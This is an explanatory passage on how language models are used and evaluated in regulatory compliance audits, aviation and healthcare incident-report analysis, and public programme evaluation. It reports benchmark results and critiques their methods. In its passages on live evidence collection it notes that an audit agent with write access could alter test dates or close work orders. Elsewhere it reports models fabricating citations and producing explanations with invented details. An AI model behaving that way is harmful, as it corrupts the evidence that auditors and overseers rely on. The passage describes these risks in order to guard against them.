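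This result looks worse than it is, because many of the case descriptions probably gave the answer away, and the standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the relevant words. The largest model also had only 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. The models could evidently use a rule when the verdict depended on it, but their accuracy scores did not show when they had done so. Telling the models to quote the relevant clause first did not significantly improve accuracy, and it made one model slightly less accurate on the cases the instruction was meant to help with.

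The same test is easy to run on any compliance agent. In the pump case, an auditor could supply a file with a properly dated reason, delete the grace clause and check that the verdict on the 33-day gap changes from "met" to "not met".

### Translating the rule into code

The alternative is to have a model turn the rule into a small program once and run the program on every case. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, give each provision three parts: a condition for when it applies, a condition for compliance, and an effect, which lets one provision change how another works. An exception such as the grace period is an effect. The pump rule might look like this:

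```
applies:   reactor_in_use
effect:    if reason_recorded_in_time, limit = 38 days
           otherwise, limit = 31 days
complies:  days_since_last_test <= limit
           and flow >= 40
```

One model writes the code and another scores it on five points, including whether it follows the rule's logic and handles missing values. The two repeat this up to ten times. Without this loop, the system produced code that would not run. The results got worse with 14 rounds instead of ten.

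For each case, a model then answers small questions about the facts, such as whether the reactor was in use in March. Kim and colleagues split every question into who, what, when and where. The answer to each part is true, false, or "none" if the record does not settle it.

The "when" question changed the finding in one Korean case. An agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. When the team asked a model directly, the model's answer was that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the arrangement. But the law requires that people be able to look up this information at any time, and it was unavailable for 16 months.

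The team compared the two methods on cases under the EU's AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and South Korea's privacy law. The Korean cases came from 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator. GPT-5 wrote the code, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the cases under both methods. Violations are the positive class, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

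| | AI Act | GDPR | Korean law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct verdict: recall** | 96.0% | 72.8% | 87.5% |
| **Direct verdict: F1** | 46.0% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| **Code: recall** | 84.5% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| **Code: F1** | 90.7% | 61.2% | 55.3% |

The code had a much higher F1 than the direct method on all three laws, mostly because it produced fewer false fails. On the Korean cases, the scores imply that more than 80% of the direct method's fail verdicts were false, compared with just under 60% of the code's. But the code missed more violations on two of the three laws, so an auditor who is mainly worried about false passes might still prefer the direct method.

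The code method's advantage also shrinks against stronger models. On questions about US telemarketing rules, it scored 92.0%, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 on its own. On US tax law, it scored 82.7%, and the best single model scored 81.3%. The tax scores varied by about three points between runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The better argument for code is that people can check it. An engineer can run the pump rule with gaps of 31, 32, 38 and 39 days and see whether the result changes where it should. The same code then runs on every case, and each finding can include the condition that failed. *AspisAI* (2026) describes a system that links each finding to the clause, the coded rule and the property of the evidence that fell short. In one example, the evidence showed only 85% coverage, with one database upgrade still pending.

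However, a mistake in the code repeats in every case. If someone forgets the proviso about recording a reason, every operator with a 33-day gap passes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checking loop shows the code is well formed but cannot guarantee that it keeps the meaning of the law, so an expert still has to compare the code with the law.

Audit teams also need to decide how to treat "none". When a condition is unproven, Kim and colleagues count that against finding a violation, following the burden of proof in the cases they studied. But under a licence, the operator normally has to show that it complies, and the same default would pass the 33-day gap with no reason on file. A "none" can also mean that the model overlooked a fact in the record. In either case, the auditor can use the list of "none" answers to see which documents to look for or request.

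### "Adequate" and "reasonable"

Suppose the grace clause required an "adequate" reason. Code can check that a reason exists and when the operator wrote it, but a model or a person has to judge whether "technician on leave" is adequate. A programmer could replace the word "adequate" with a list of accepted reasons, but that list would be policy, so the regulator should approve it.

Code can still narrow down what needs judging. Korean law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach "without delay". In one case that Kim and colleagues describe, the organisation notified people soon after receiving its investigation results, but the police had reported the breach four months earlier. The code measured the delay from the police report. Four months is late under almost any interpretation, but a delay of four days would still have needed judgement.

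### Benchmarks against expert verdicts

Experts also disagree about whether evidence meets a requirement, which limits what a benchmark can show. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked whether documentation for invented AI systems met articles of the EU's AI Act. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, paired passages from companies' financial statements with paragraphs of international accounting standards. *PROBE* (2026) covers AI agents that are supposed to follow written policies, and *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) covers automated software workflows checked against a list of good practices.

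| Study | Cases with expert labels | Agreement of models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | 120 excerpts, three experts each | Weighted kappa 0.62 to 0.86 (ten models) |
| Akasukpe and colleagues | 8,837 pairs, mostly one analyst each | Kappa 0.02 to 0.28 (three models) |
| *PROBE* | 207 policy checks, two annotators | Near chance (one model judge) |
| *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* | 79 checklist items | 87% agreement (GPT-5) |

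The scores in the first two rows measure different things. In the AI Act study, experts and models rated the likelihood of compliance from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, came within one point of the median expert on all but 7 excerpts. But o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts as more compliant than the median expert did and only 1.7% as less compliant, a bias that would lead to false passes. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its agreement with the experts.

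The experts agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.65). For one credit-scoring system, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A language model wrote all the excerpts, and real documentation is probably messier.

In the accounting study, three models sorted 20,000 pairs into "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable", and analysts labelled the hard cases, on which the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" for 95.5% of these cases and was right 18.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.7% of the time, slightly below the 73.9% that answering "not applicable" every time would have scored. A majority vote of the three models scored 64.1%, worse than Gemini alone, because GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong. A classifier that the team trained on the analysts' labels, using the text and the three models' answers, scored 82.4%.

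The analysts often disagreed as well, with a kappa of 0.39 on the 161 pairs that three of them labelled. Nobody checked the 11,161 pairs on which the models were unanimous, so the study cannot show how often all three models were wrong. "Not complied" meant only that one passage did not meet the requirement, and another page of the same accounts might have met it.

In *PROBE*, the two annotators disagreed on just one case, so the task was clear. The model judge flagged 77% of the cases as violations, while the annotators found violations in 20%. The judge wrongly failed 121 cases and wrongly passed 4. On the software workflows, 43% of cases still needed manual checking after GPT-5 tried to settle disagreements between other models.

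The AI Act and accounting studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The results still show that models can err heavily in either direction, so a team has to measure its own system's bias on the kind of cases it handles.

### Agents that audit websites

Most of these benchmarks supply the model with evidence. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent that had to find the evidence itself. California's privacy law gives people the right to ask companies for the data held about them. The team looked for dark patterns (design features that mislead or obstruct users) on the pages where 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, take these requests.

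For 100 of the sites, one person went through the request process, stopping before submission, and recorded every page. Two annotators labelled the dark patterns. Their agreement was modest on the first 20 sites (kappa 0.52) and rose to 0.74 on the next 20 after they discussed their differences. One annotator then labelled the other 60. An agent running on GPT-5 followed the same procedure and looked for eight patterns, such as extra steps, conflicting instructions and hidden information.

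The agent classified 70.8% of site-and-pattern pairs correctly when given only definitions. Telling it that it was a regulatory auditor made it flag more pairs, and accuracy fell to 63.6%. Adding worked examples raised accuracy to 83.5%, and adding examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 86.7%, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 74.4%. The team drew many of the examples from the same 100 sites on which it tested the agent, so the scores with examples are probably somewhat too high.

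The agent was good at spotting patterns visible on a single page. It caught every distracting visual element but only 40.5% of hidden information, which was often behind expandable sections or disguised links. It also made errors when judging what was reasonable. For example, asking for some proof of identity protects people from impostors, but demanding a government ID or a face scan may be excessive. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent record what it observed separately from its judgement of whether that was reasonable, and mark borderline cases as uncertain.

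These scores cover only sites where the agent finished the job. It completed 87% of the 100 labelled sites and 79% of the other 356, although the browser software reported success on 95% and 89% respectively. Crashes, timeouts and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused about half of the failures. In about another quarter, the agent reached the form but did not reveal all its fields. If dark patterns are as common on the unfinished sites, the agent would find about 65% of them across all 100 labelled sites (0.87 × 0.744).

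Sun and colleagues conclude that such agents suit triage, where the agent flags likely problems with evidence and people decide the borderline cases. At about $0.52 per site, this seems a sensible way to decide where to look first. It would be a poor way to clear sites, because a reviewer who opens only the flagged ones never sees the problems the agent missed on the others.

### Who pays for each kind of error

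As with the hospital's generator, a false fail on the pump costs the operator money, while a false pass puts the people who live near the reactor at risk.

If an agent can estimate the probability p that a requirement is not met, the costs determine when it should raise an alarm. Let C be the cost of a false pass and c the cost of a false fail. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when pC is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

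p > c / (C + c)

If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, an assessor should fail the evidence when the probability that the requirement is unmet exceeds 50%. If a false pass is 99 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1%. An operator that counts only its own losses will choose a higher threshold than its neighbours would, so a regulator has good reason to ask how the operator chose it.

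The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. On the disputed accounting pairs, GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 81 percentage points on average. A team would have to correct such estimates against labelled cases, and would need a large sample to show that false passes are rare.

False fails can hurt the public too. At 20 minutes each, the 121 false fails in *PROBE* would take about 40 hours to clear, time that inspectors could not spend on real violations. If an inspector wrongly fails a care home, its residents may have to move.

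### Collecting evidence from live systems

Auditors used to gather screenshots and exported files, which could be out of date before anyone read them. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes how compliance platforms such as Vanta and Drata now connect to a company's cloud, code and login systems, fetch their settings on a schedule and check them against a list of required controls. An agent could similarly query the reactor's maintenance database daily and report a late test on day 32 instead of at the end of the year.

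The agent is usually required to have read-only access, so it can view records and settings but cannot change them. An agent with write access could close an overdue work order or "correct" a test date, and the auditor would then rely on altered evidence. It could also damage a system that people depend on. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a financial technology company, adds that a decision record is not independent evidence if the agent can write it itself. It recommends keeping agents' credentials away from the controls and taking approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

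Some designs also protect evidence after it is collected. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that attach a cryptographic proof to the evidence they package for US government cloud assessments. The proof lets an assessor confirm that each item matches the original log entry, but not that the entry was true when it was made.

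Read-only access does not make the evidence complete either. If the pump operator wrote the reason for the late test in a paper binder, the agent will not find it in the database, and a person will have to check the binder.

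## Finding patterns and causes in safety incident reports

Unlike an auditor checking a pump log against a licence, analysts who read incident reports often don't know what to look for, because they are looking for hazards that no rule covers yet. They work from accounts by people who each saw only part of an event. The large reporting systems receive more reports than their staff can study in depth, so researchers have tried using text classifiers and language models to analyse them.

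### What incident systems hold

The best-known collection of safety incident reports is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but only people inside United heard about it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, now funds ASRS to spread such warnings, and NASA runs it as a neutral party.

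Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send reports to ASRS. In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days and meets some other conditions. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the aviation safety foundation ACSF, gives a figure of about 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025.

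Two analysts screen every report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event into one record and choose some records for detailed coding, during which they may telephone the reporter. They then remove identifying details and destroy the original. The public database therefore holds an edited narrative, the analyst's codes (including a "primary problem") and usually the analyst's short synopsis.

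If a report describes a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can fix it. In one 2023 case, two aviation charts showed different turn directions for a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA replied that it would correct the charts by October.

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that ASRS staff do not verify reports and cannot confirm their details. The FAA adds that people differ in how willing they are to report, so ASRS data should generally not be used to measure trends, though it can be very effective for identifying hazards. If reports of fatigue double, crews may be more tired, or a union may have asked its members to report. Even a perfect classifier could not determine which explanation is right from the number of reports. Labelling errors would bias the count further, as they do in programme evaluation.

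Health care has similar systems. In England, NHS staff record events such as falls and wrong doses in the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. The records combine free text with fixed fields, and the person who fills in the form chooses the level of harm. A model trained on that field would learn to imitate a nurse or doctor who, soon after the event, may not yet know how the patient will fare. In ASRS, a specialist analyst chooses the primary problem, so a model trained on it would learn to imitate the analyst.

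People use models on these reports for four purposes, and each needs different evidence. A report from a crew that turned the wrong way in the holding pattern would raise these questions:

| Use | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sorting** | Is this mainly a chart problem or a crew problem? | The verdicts of trained analysts |
| **Extracting facts** | Where did it happen, and in which phase of flight? | The words of the report |
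| **Spotting warning signs** | Does it reveal a hazard that nobody has fixed? | A check by whoever publishes the charts |
| **Attributing cause** | Did the chart make the crew turn the wrong way? | Radar data, cockpit records, interviews |

### Sorting reports

Researchers used neural networks to sort safety reports well before today's language models existed. In *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification*, Nanyonga and Wild (2025) summarised their earlier work on reports from the United States, Australia and an international accident website. The networks identified the level of aircraft damage correctly in about 90% of cases. Their accuracy in identifying the phase of flight was 87% on the Australian dataset of more than 53,000 reports and 64% on the website's dataset of about 4,400. Narratives usually state the damage and phase of flight outright, whereas choosing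 the main problem takes more judgement.

A test score also depends on which text the model reads. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, took cases that several people had written about and trained a separate model on each kind of text, keeping the cases, labels and train-test split the same. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories equally.

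The ASRS models classified reports by whether the primary problem was the aircraft or something else. One set used the reporter's narrative, with a median length of 178 words, and another used the analyst's synopsis, with a median of 19. We might expect the synopsis to reveal the label, because the analyst who writes it also assigns the label. An analyst who attributes an incident to a faulty flap will probably mention the flap in a one-sentence summary and leave out the confusion on the radio.

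The synopsis helped, but only slightly. A recurrent neural network, which reads words in order, scored about 0.890 on synopses and 0.875 on narratives. RoBERTa, an older pretrained language model, showed the same average gain of 0.015. Classifiers that only counted words gained nothing. One word-counting classifier scored higher than the recurrent network on narratives but lower on synopses, so a team could choose the weaker model if it tested them on a different type of text from the one it planned to use. When Ihshaish and colleagues hid every word that appears in the category names, the score on synopses fell by 0.005 but stayed above the score on narratives.

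Even a small advantage from using the synopsis is misleading if the system is meant to screen new reports, because nobody has written a synopsis for them yet. Using the synopsis is legitimate when the system checks codes that analysts have already assigned.

A second person had also reported some of the events. Models trained on first reporters' narratives scored 0.165 to 0.187 lower on the second person's account. The gap fell to about zero where the second account was nearly as long as the first, so missing detail probably explains much of it.

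The choice of text mattered far more in repair records from GE Aerospace, which funded the study and employs two of its authors. The models had to predict which parts of a cockpit display a workshop would replace, and the labels came from parts records rather than from the texts.

| Text | When someone writes it | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer's complaint** | Before the unit reaches the workshop | 0.327 |
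| **Technician's report** | After diagnosis | 0.783 |
| **Repair note** | During or after the repair | 0.910 |

The largest improvement from changing the model was 0.092. A company that wants to order parts before the unit arrives has only the complaint, perhaps "display blanks intermittently in flight", because no technician has diagnosed the fault yet. The score of 0.910 was measured on repair notes, so it doesn't show how well a model would work with only the complaint. Better questions on the complaint form might help more than a better model, although Ihshaish and colleagues did not test this.

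Labels can also be wrong. GE engineers reviewed 168 technician reports that a model had misclassified and concluded that in 126 of them the text and the parts record disagreed. They attributed only 35 of the errors to the model. These figures are rough because the engineers could see the model's answers and did not review reports it had classified correctly.

Before relying on a sorting system, investigators would need to test it on the text available at the time of sorting, with the real mix of categories. The ASRS test used equal numbers of aircraft and other problems, so its scores do not carry over to the normal flow of reports. If the system will check old codes, comparing two models may be a good way to choose cases for a second look. The model given narratives and the one given synopses disagreed on 11.3% of cases, and reviewing these disagreements found more errors than reviewing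 the same number of lowest-confidence cases.

### Extracting facts

Extraction turns each report into a list of facts, and sometimes a diagram of causes and effects, whereas sorting gives it a single label. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a very small language model (1.7 billion parameters) on 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). These narratives are more complete than a typical voluntary report because investigators wrote them.

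Three aviation specialists marked 3,763 concepts in the narratives, sorted into eight categories such as hazards, human factors and consequences. They also marked 467 directed relations, such as a gust contributing to a loss of control. A relation counted as correct only if the model named the right two concepts, type of link and direction. The model also had to quote the narrative to support its concepts and return everything in a fixed format.

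The team tested the model with no worked examples, with one, with the same four for every narrative, and with the four most similar to each narrative, which software retrieved from a pool of 12 annotated cases. Unlike the retrieval in drafting systems, this gave the model examples of how to do the task but no information about the accident itself.

| Worked examples | Concept F1 | Relation F1 | Quotations found word for word | Output fully in the required format |
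|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3.7% | 0% | No usable quotations | 9.7% |
| **One** | 30.8% | 7.0% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| **Four, fixed** | 31.5% | 5.1% | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| **Four, retrieved** | 32.3% | 4.5% | 59.5% | 33.3% |

One example made a large difference, but retrieval added little. On concepts, retrieval scored 0.75 percentage points higher than four fixed examples (95% confidence interval −0.92 to 2.40), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Retrieval increased the share of exact quotations but reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs. Under every condition, the model missed more than three quarters of the concepts, and it did worse on longer narratives.

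The examples may also have led the model to favour some categories over others. With retrieval, the F1 for environmental factors rose from 0.5% to 12.6%, while the F1 for human factors fell from 16.0% to 5.4%. The retrieved examples contained about twice as many environmental factors as the fixed set and about half as many human factors. An analyst who used the output to compare weather with crew error could therefore find a difference that came from the choice of examples, not from the incidents. Nanyonga and colleagues did not vary this mix on its own, so the explanation is a guess.

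They also tried Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on 35 of the narratives. Given one example, it reached 51.4% on concepts and 34.6% on relations. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. They are more relevant to an organisation that must keep confidential reports on its own computers and can only run a small model there.

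Other systems have scored much higher, but often on easier tests. Nanyonga and colleagues describe a system by Xiang and others that built a causal diagram from 343 NTSB reports. On 50 of those reports, more than 95% of the causal factors it produced were correct, but that figure does not account for factors the system missed. The system could also sometimes have copied the answer, because it read the investigators' statement of probable cause, which Nanyonga and colleagues withheld from their own models.

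As with the figures in a drafted safety analysis, software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source but not that it supports the extracted fact. A model could list wind as a hazard and correctly quote "gusting to 25 knots" from a sentence explaining that the wind had dropped before the accident. Investigators who want to count facts across thousands of reports would also need to know the model's recall for each category, measured on reports that people have annotated in full.

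### Spotting rare warning signs

A precursor is an event that could have become an accident under slightly different circumstances. Suppose that 10,000 reports, about what ASRS receives in a month, contain 50 true precursors. That number is plausible because ASRS has sent out 7,436 alerts in its history, about 36 for every 10,000 reports. Suppose also that a model flags 90% of the precursors (its recall) and correctly does not flag 95% of the other reports (its specificity).

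| | Precursor | Not a precursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The model finds 45 of the 50 precursors, but it also raises about 498 false alarms because it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 other reports. Only about 8% of its alerts are real. On a test set with equal numbers of precursors and other reports, the same model would have a precision of 95%. For half of its alerts to be real at the true rate of 50 precursors in 10,000 reports, its specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

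A system for explaining hard landings would have a similar problem. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used flight recorder data from Airbus A320s instead of written reports. They found 282 hard landings in 37,929 flights and added 422 normal flights to make a set of 704. The most precise version of their system had a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 64.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test on 141 flights in which the system caught 36 of 56 hard landings and raised 6 false alarms on 85 normal flights. At the same rates, it would find about 181 hard landings in the full set of flights and raise about 2,660 false alarms, for a precision of about 6%. Airlines do not need this system to detect hard landings, because Xu and colleagues define them by a reading from the aircraft's own accelerometer. No comparable sensor exists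 for precursors in written reports.

A model with 8% precision can still be useful. A person who read only its 543 alerts would find 90% of the precursors after reading about 5% of the reports. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the other 9,457 reports. ASRS analysts currently screen every report, so a model that discarded the unflagged ones would lose five precursors a month that an analyst might have caught. If the model only reordered the queue, analysts would still read those five, but later.

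The misses are hard to measure. A random sample of 500 reports from the 9,457 without an alert would contain none of the five misses about three times in four. A better test would mix reports that led to past alerts with ordinary ones and count how many of the alert-related reports the model catches. That test would still contain only hazards that analysts had recognised, and the model might do worse on new kinds.

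Some researchers try to anticipate new kinds of event by generating scenarios. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) built a tool that starts from an outcome, such as damage to an aircraft, and produces a list of contributing factors and a story that connects them. They used 9,964 ASRS reports and set aside a fifth for testing. Of their plain configurations, they preferred Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with three past reports in the prompt. Its output was invalid 13% of the time, for instance because it described a different outcome from the one requested. In a second design, a search program chose the factors and the language model wrote only the story, which eliminated invalid factor lists.

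The search program scores each set of factors for plausibility:

π = Σ δₖ / C(p, k)

Here p is the number of factors and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. δₖ is the number of those groups that have occurred with the outcome in at least one past report, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to p. Suppose the factors are icing and darkness and the outcome is an emergency landing. If past reports link each factor to an emergency landing but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. A single report with both raises it to 2, and a thousand more would not change it. The score therefore measures precedent and not probability, as Mascia and colleagues make clear. (They also print a second form of the formula, which gives different values.)

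The tool's links to real reports need similar care, because they point to comparable cases and not to the scenario's sources. The software finds them by searching the held-out reports for those that most resemble the finished scenario. Mascia and colleagues also measure realism by resemblance to those reports, so a scenario unlike any of them would score badly even if it described a real danger. Such a tool can suggest combinations for specialists to discuss. Before adding one to a hazard log, they would need to confirm that it could happen on the aircraft and routes in question, and use other data to estimate how often.

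### Why a fluent account is not a causal finding

Xu and colleagues built their system mainly to explain hard landings. It first converts recorder readings into phrases such as "extremely high", based on how unusual the readings are. A conventional statistical model then predicts whether the landing was hard. The language model receives this prediction, along with one similar normal landing and one similar hard one. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a description of what would have made the landing normal.

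In one landing, the aircraft took 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet. According to the model's explanation, the pilot may have started the flare, the raising of the nose that slows the descent, too late or not at all, and a flare of more than 3.5 seconds could have produced a normal landing. Xu and colleagues compared this explanation with the recorder curves and found that it matched.

The explanation may well be right, but this check cannot establish that. The curves and the model's input come from the same recorder, so agreement between them shows only that the model described the data accurately. The short time in the explanation is also largely another way of saying that the aircraft came down fast, since covering 20 feet in 2.25 seconds means descending at about 530 feet a minute. The detailed check covered only this one landing, which the system had classified correctly.

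Xu and colleagues also cite as a strength that the system treated the pilot's actions as the main cause and the wind as secondary. But they had prompted the model to relate unusual readings directly to pilot operations and aerodynamics. A safety manager who did not know this might order more pilot training when the real problem was a runway with difficult winds. Three language models put the most weight on the same measurements, but this is weak support because they all received the same kind of prompt.

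Voluntary reports are a weaker basis for causal claims than flight recorder data. Crews write them from memory, after learning how the event ended, and can't describe what the controller saw. A crew that turned the wrong way may believe the chart misled them, or may prefer that explanation to admitting they misread it. An AI model can turn their account into a clear causal chain from chart to wrong turn, but this adds no evidence.

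Combining many incident reports does not show whether a factor such as fatigue raises risk. Suppose 30 of 100 reports about flying at the wrong altitude mention fatigue. If 30% of crews on comparable flights without incident were just as tired, the reports are no evidence that fatigue raised the risk. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) holds almost nothing about uneventful flights, so no model can make this comparison from the ASRS database alone.

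Specialists also disagree about what a narrative shows. In the NTSB study, Nanyonga and colleagues compared the answers that three reviewers gave on 232 narratives before the reviewers settled their differences. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.86 on whether a narrative contained a technical factor, 0.52 on whether it contained any causal relation, and only 0.06 on whether it contained a contributing factor. This last figure exaggerates the disagreement, because all three reviewers found no contributing factor in 220 of the narratives, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is so common. But the three reviewers never all found a contributing factor in the same narrative. A model's score on contributing factors would therefore depend heavily on whose judgement the reference set followed.

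A convincing explanation can also describe the wrong event. Mascia and colleagues quote, as an example ASRS record, a report about a warning light for the wing slats, which the crew handled with a checklist before landing. Their explanation describes a pilot who could not reduce power, confusion on the radio and a full turn before landing, none of which appears in the quoted narrative. These details may come from another part of the record, but a reader who saw only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

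NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an older paper in favour of confidential reporting, describes even full accident investigations as reasoning after the event, often from incomplete facts, to a plausible chain of causes. Investigators can at least look for the missing facts. To accept a cause that a model proposed, they would need evidence from outside the report's narrative, such as radar tracks, maintenance records or interviews, and would need to show that it fits that cause better than the alternatives. For a claim about many events, they would also need data on comparable flights or patients where nothing went wrong.

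A model can still help by listing the questions a report leaves unanswered, such as which chart the crew had in front of them and whether the controller had given a direction. In ASRS, these questions have to be asked before analysts remove the reporter's name and destroy the original, because after that nobody can call the crew.

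## Evaluating public programmes

Programme evaluators need to establish what a programme delivered, what changed for the people it was meant to help, and how much of that change the programme caused. They can often collect data on both the people it served and similar people it did not, unlike analysts who have only incident reports.

Suppose 4,000 people apply for a job training course with 2,000 places, and the employment ministry draws lots. A year later, interviewers ask everyone in both groups about their work, and evaluators code each answer for whether the person has a steady job. Some trainees would have found a steady job without the course, so evaluators estimate how many from the applicants who lost the draw, the comparison group. If 40% of the trainees and 30% of the comparison group have steady jobs, the course raised the share by about 10 percentage points.

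Much of an evaluator's work is reading. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, for example, checks every completion report that Bank staff write about their own projects. It works from documents alone and has 180 days for each review, so it has an obvious use for language models.

### Screening, extracting, coding and drafting

Evaluators often look first for earlier studies of similar programmes, and a model can screen the search results. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Balancing innovation and rigor*, which describes guidance the group wrote with the evaluators of a UN agricultural fund, suggests that a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 may be enough for a first literature search. If 200 of 5,000 search results are relevant, a model with those scores would flag 250 results, including 150 relevant studies, and miss the other 50. This does little harm if the missing studies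 resemble the rest. But if the model mostly misses studies of failed programmes, perhaps because their authors describe them in vaguer terms, the review will make such programmes look more successful than they are. The group asks for higher scores when a model judges whether projects met their targets.

Evaluators then extract facts from the documents they have found. 3ie, a non-profit that evaluates development programmes, used GPT-5 to read hundreds of research proposals and publications and compare funded with unfunded proposals. The model extracted simple items, such as the year of publication, and items that took judgement, such as whether the researchers described working with stakeholders. Its accuracy against human annotations ranged from 90% to 100%, depending on the item.

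Interviews may need to be translated and stripped of identifying details before anyone can code them. *From Pilot to Practice* (Nelson, Glucroft and Pucilowski, 2026) reports trials by the contractor Social Impact with the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US development agency. When asked to find identifying details in transcripts, ChatGPT sometimes marked whole paragraphs, so the team went back to doing this by hand. Machine translation went better and saved more than $30,000 on an evaluation in Niger. But the tools sometimes changed a conversation so that it made more sense, which meant a coder could receive a clearer answer than the person gave. The quality of the coding varied with the model, the prompt, the background information and the codebook, which lists the codes and their definitions, and no single configuration was right.

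Evaluators also use models to draft summaries and reports. CGIAR, an agricultural research network, cites a 2026 study in which 13 models fabricated citations at rates of 14% to 95%. Fabricated sources have appeared in published work, including a review that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government.

Few trials have measured how well AI works in policy evaluation. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review by the Innovation and Research Caucus for the British research funder UKRI, found little evidence on the question.

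### Trials of the UK's Consult tool

The UK government has tested using language models to code text on a much larger scale. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to analyse public consultations, in which a government asks people for their views before deciding on a policy. Analysts code the replies much as evaluators code interviews, although the replies do not measure a programme's effect. Consult looks for recurring themes, policy staff edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each reply.

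In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies. All three evaluations score each reply separately and average the scores. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the reply's F1 score is 0.8.

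| Exercise | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, two people or groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosmetic procedures** | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier exercise) |
| **Water industry** | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| **Health and disability benefits** | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the last row that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. The design of the test made this result likely. Reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed the ones they disagreed with, and two people who each lightly edit the same draft usually end up closer to the draft than to each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged on 73% of replies. If two reviewers each did that independently, both would leave the themes unchanged on only 53% of replies, and on the rest they would match only where they made the same changes.

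The two scores also come from different phases of the trial, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases. On a separate set of replies from an organised campaign, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 that reviewers scored against each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86. Such a large jump suggests the theme list or the reviewers' habits had changed. A fairer test would have people code the replies without seeing Consult's answers.

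The press release on the water review makes another uneven comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This is uneven because Consult had two chances to match, while each group had only one. The F1 scores in the table are a better guide, and they show a much smaller advantage for Consult.

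Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy staff than exact counts, and that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking. The average theme moved by only about one place, but on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 replies for the first and 277 for the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. On four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places. Reviewers also marked 793 replies as giving a reason that was not on the list, compared with 47 for Consult, so new views could easily go unnoticed.

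Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Incubator for AI is testing the tool on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### How labelling errors change an effect

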